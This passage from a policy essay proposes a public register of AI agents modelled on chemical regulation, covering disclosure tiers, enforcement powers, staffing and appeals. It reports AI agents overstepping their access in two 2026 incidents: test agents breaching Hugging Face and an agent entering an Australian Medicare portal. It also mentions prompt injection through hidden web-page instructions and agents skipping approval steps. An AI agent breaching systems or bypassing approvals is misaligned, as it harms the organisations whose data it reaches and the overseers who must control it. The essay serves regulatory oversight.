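| Purpose, and whether a human approves each decision | Everyone, if the agent makes decisions about people; otherwise only the authority |
| Whether the agent may place a particular order | A supplier or bank that has received the order, as a yes or no |
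| Permissions, limits, model version, test results, names of supervisors | The authority, and incident investigators who agree to keep them secret |
| Logs of instances | The operator, until the authority demands them |

Norvale's recruitment agent would therefore have a fuller public entry than its purchasing agent. Applicants have an interest in knowing how Norvale selects them, but a hinge maker only needs to know whether an order is genuine. The service should give its yes-or-no answer only about a real order that the agent has signed. Otherwise, a thief could find the agent's limit by asking about €1,000, €2,000 and so on.

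Norvale would have to justify keeping anything further secret, and each confidentiality claim would expire, as has been the rule for chemicals since 2016. Chemical claims last ten years, but one year would be more sensible for AI agents because they change so quickly.

Thieves would want the restricted part of the register, and governments do lose data. The authority could reduce the damage from a breach by storing only broad categories, such as "can spend money without approval", and leaving the exact list of tools with the operator. The register would hold a digital fingerprint of that list, so the operator could not change it undetected after an incident. This would slow searches, because officials would have to ask operators for details, but the delay would probably be worth it for agents that handle money.

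Keeping secret which agents are vulnerable makes attacks less precise but doesn't prevent them, because an attacker can put a hidden instruction on a web page and wait for a vulnerable agent to read it. Secrecy therefore does not replace a proper cap in the ordering system.

### Powers over a registered agent

The authority would need four powers. The time limits are suggestions.

| Power | When the authority may use it | Limits |
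|---|---|---|
| Demand information from an operator, vendor, model supplier or hosting company | At any time, without first showing danger | Five working days to reply, or 24 hours during an incident |
| Trace an action to its operator | After a complaint or incident with some evidence, such as a payment record | Only the instances involved |
| Limit or suspend an agent | On reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm | The narrowest measure that works; 14 days unless the authority issues a full decision |
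| Have operators notify people affected | After a confirmed harm or the discovery of a dangerous flaw | Only the facts people need to protect themselves |

Tracing has to be fast because logs disappear. The authority should be able to order companies to keep their logs before it knows which of them is responsible. This power also needs to cover model suppliers and hosting companies, since an unregistered agent has no registration number to look up.

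Suspension is the hardest power to design. Under section 6, a chemical stayed on sale while the EPA built its case, whereas under authorisation the company has to justify continued use. Temporarily suspending an agent should work like authorisation. A mistaken suspension does limited damage because the operator can restart the software in minutes, and suspension gives Norvale a strong reason to supply the missing evidence at once. Permanently banning a whole type of agent is more like banning asbestos, and the authority should need evidence good enough for a court.

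In the case of the bank details, the authority might first order Norvale to remove the permission that day. If the ordering system doesn't allow that, a human could approve each change. The next step would be to cut the agent off from the ordering system, and the last would be to suspend it. The authority should explain in a sentence or two why a milder step would not be enough, but it should not have to calculate the costs and benefits of each step while money is leaving the account.

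It also needs to ask what will replace the agent, as the judges asked about brakes. If the purchasing agent is suspended, a busy buyer might turn to a personal AI assistant on a laptop that has no spending cap and isn't on the register. Requiring approval for each order might then be safer than suspending the agent.

If the authority acted on one agent at a time, it would face the sort of caseload Séjourné wanted to reduce. A general restriction would cover many agents at once. For example, the authority could forbid any agent to both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier, unless a human approves one of the two steps. A register would give officials a way, which the EPA lacked, to count the deployments with both permissions, ask a sample of operators what a change would cost, and compare the rule with a milder one before adopting it.

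Notification would usually go through operators. If Tallis's recruitment agent had rejected qualified people because of a fault, the authority would not have the names of the 240,000 applicants, and should not want them. It could find Tallis's 400 customers on the register and order each to write to its own applicants.

### Staff and appeals

The EPA's record suggests that lawmakers should estimate how many staff a register will need before they pass the law. The next table estimates the staff needed for a hypothetical register with 10,000 agents in tier 1, assuming each official works 200 days a year.

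| Work | Cases a year | Days per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 500 | 4 | 10 |
| Inquiries after complaints and incidents | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspensions, including appeals | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| An emergency desk, open day and night | – | – | 6 |

That comes to 23 people, before managers, lawyers and IT staff. The emergency desk needs six people to keep one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week. If a government will pay for only ten people, it should register fewer kinds of agent. If it kept the wider duties and missed every deadline, operators would learn that the rules aren't enforced. The money should also come from a source that doesn't expire every few months, as the EPA's fee authority now does.

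Operators need a quick way to appeal a suspension, since a competitor could file a false complaint just before Norvale's busiest week. A reviewer from outside the authority could decide within three working days whether to lift the suspension, with a full court case possible later. Litigation alone would be far too slow. The courts took about two years over the methylene chloride rule, and many agents would be deployed and retired in that time.

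### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents from 2026 show how much of this would have helped. The first is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agents ran on unreleased models that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities. A register of deployed agents might never have listed them, because they had been used only in tests.

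Listing them would not have stopped the attack either, because a register entry does not fix a faulty test environment, but it might have shortened the search for the source. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). An authority with the power to demand information could have asked each large developer on 16 July whether it was running such tests and whether all its agents were accounted for. That might have saved up to five days, if OpenAI had been able to answer.

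It would make sense to include such tests in the register, with one entry per testing programme rather than per test agent. The entry would give the authority a night-time contact and describe how the developer contains its agents. Inspectors could then check the containment, which is more likely to prevent a breach than the entry itself.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September, the news outlet Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Stronger access controls might have kept the agent out of the portal, but registration would not have.

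A register could have shortened the three-month silence only if it had listed the agent, Australian officials had been able to use it, and OpenAI had known about the breach and reported it honestly. The renewal scheme for tier 1 requires an operator to confirm its entry every month, including the field for incidents, so under those conditions the officials would have heard by about July. A plain duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the limit that EU data protection law sets for breaches of personal data, would have been faster and needs no register.

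The powers would have been more useful once the breach was known. An authority could have demanded the logs, asked whether the same agent had visited other government systems, and warned the agencies that ran them. To act against a foreign operator, the authority would also have needed a legal representative in Australia or help from an American regulator.

### Would other measures do more?

Critics could reasonably conclude from these incidents that a government should spend its money on other measures. Access controls stop an intruding agent whether or not it is registered. Officials learn about actual harm from mandatory incident reports, while a register mostly lists agents that will never cause any. Liability gives operators a reason to be careful without requiring officials to review forms. None of the three creates a central list that thieves could steal.

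The critics are largely right about the two breaches. A government that can adopt only one new measure should probably not choose a register. The history of chemical regulation also supports the critics, since the EPA had its list of chemicals for decades and restricted almost nothing on it.

But the alternatives also have gaps. An applicant can't sue over a decision if she never learns that an agent made it, and a supplier can't sue an operator it can't identify. Small operators may have no money to pay damages. Incident reports cover only the harm that somebody has noticed and chosen to report. Good access controls protect only the organisations that have them, and the small firms that most need protection often don't have them.

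None of the three would find the other agents with the same fault. Suppose a security researcher discovers that a popular payment tool lets an agent skip its approval step. The first victim can report it and perhaps sue, and careful banks can block some payments, but thousands of operators may still be running the tool. The tool's vendor could often warn its customers itself, and the authority should let it. But a vendor may have sold through resellers, closed, or prefer not to advertise the fault. Its customer list also doesn't show which buyers connected the tool to an agent that can pay without approval. With a current register, the authority could write to those operators the same afternoon and follow up with any that did not answer.
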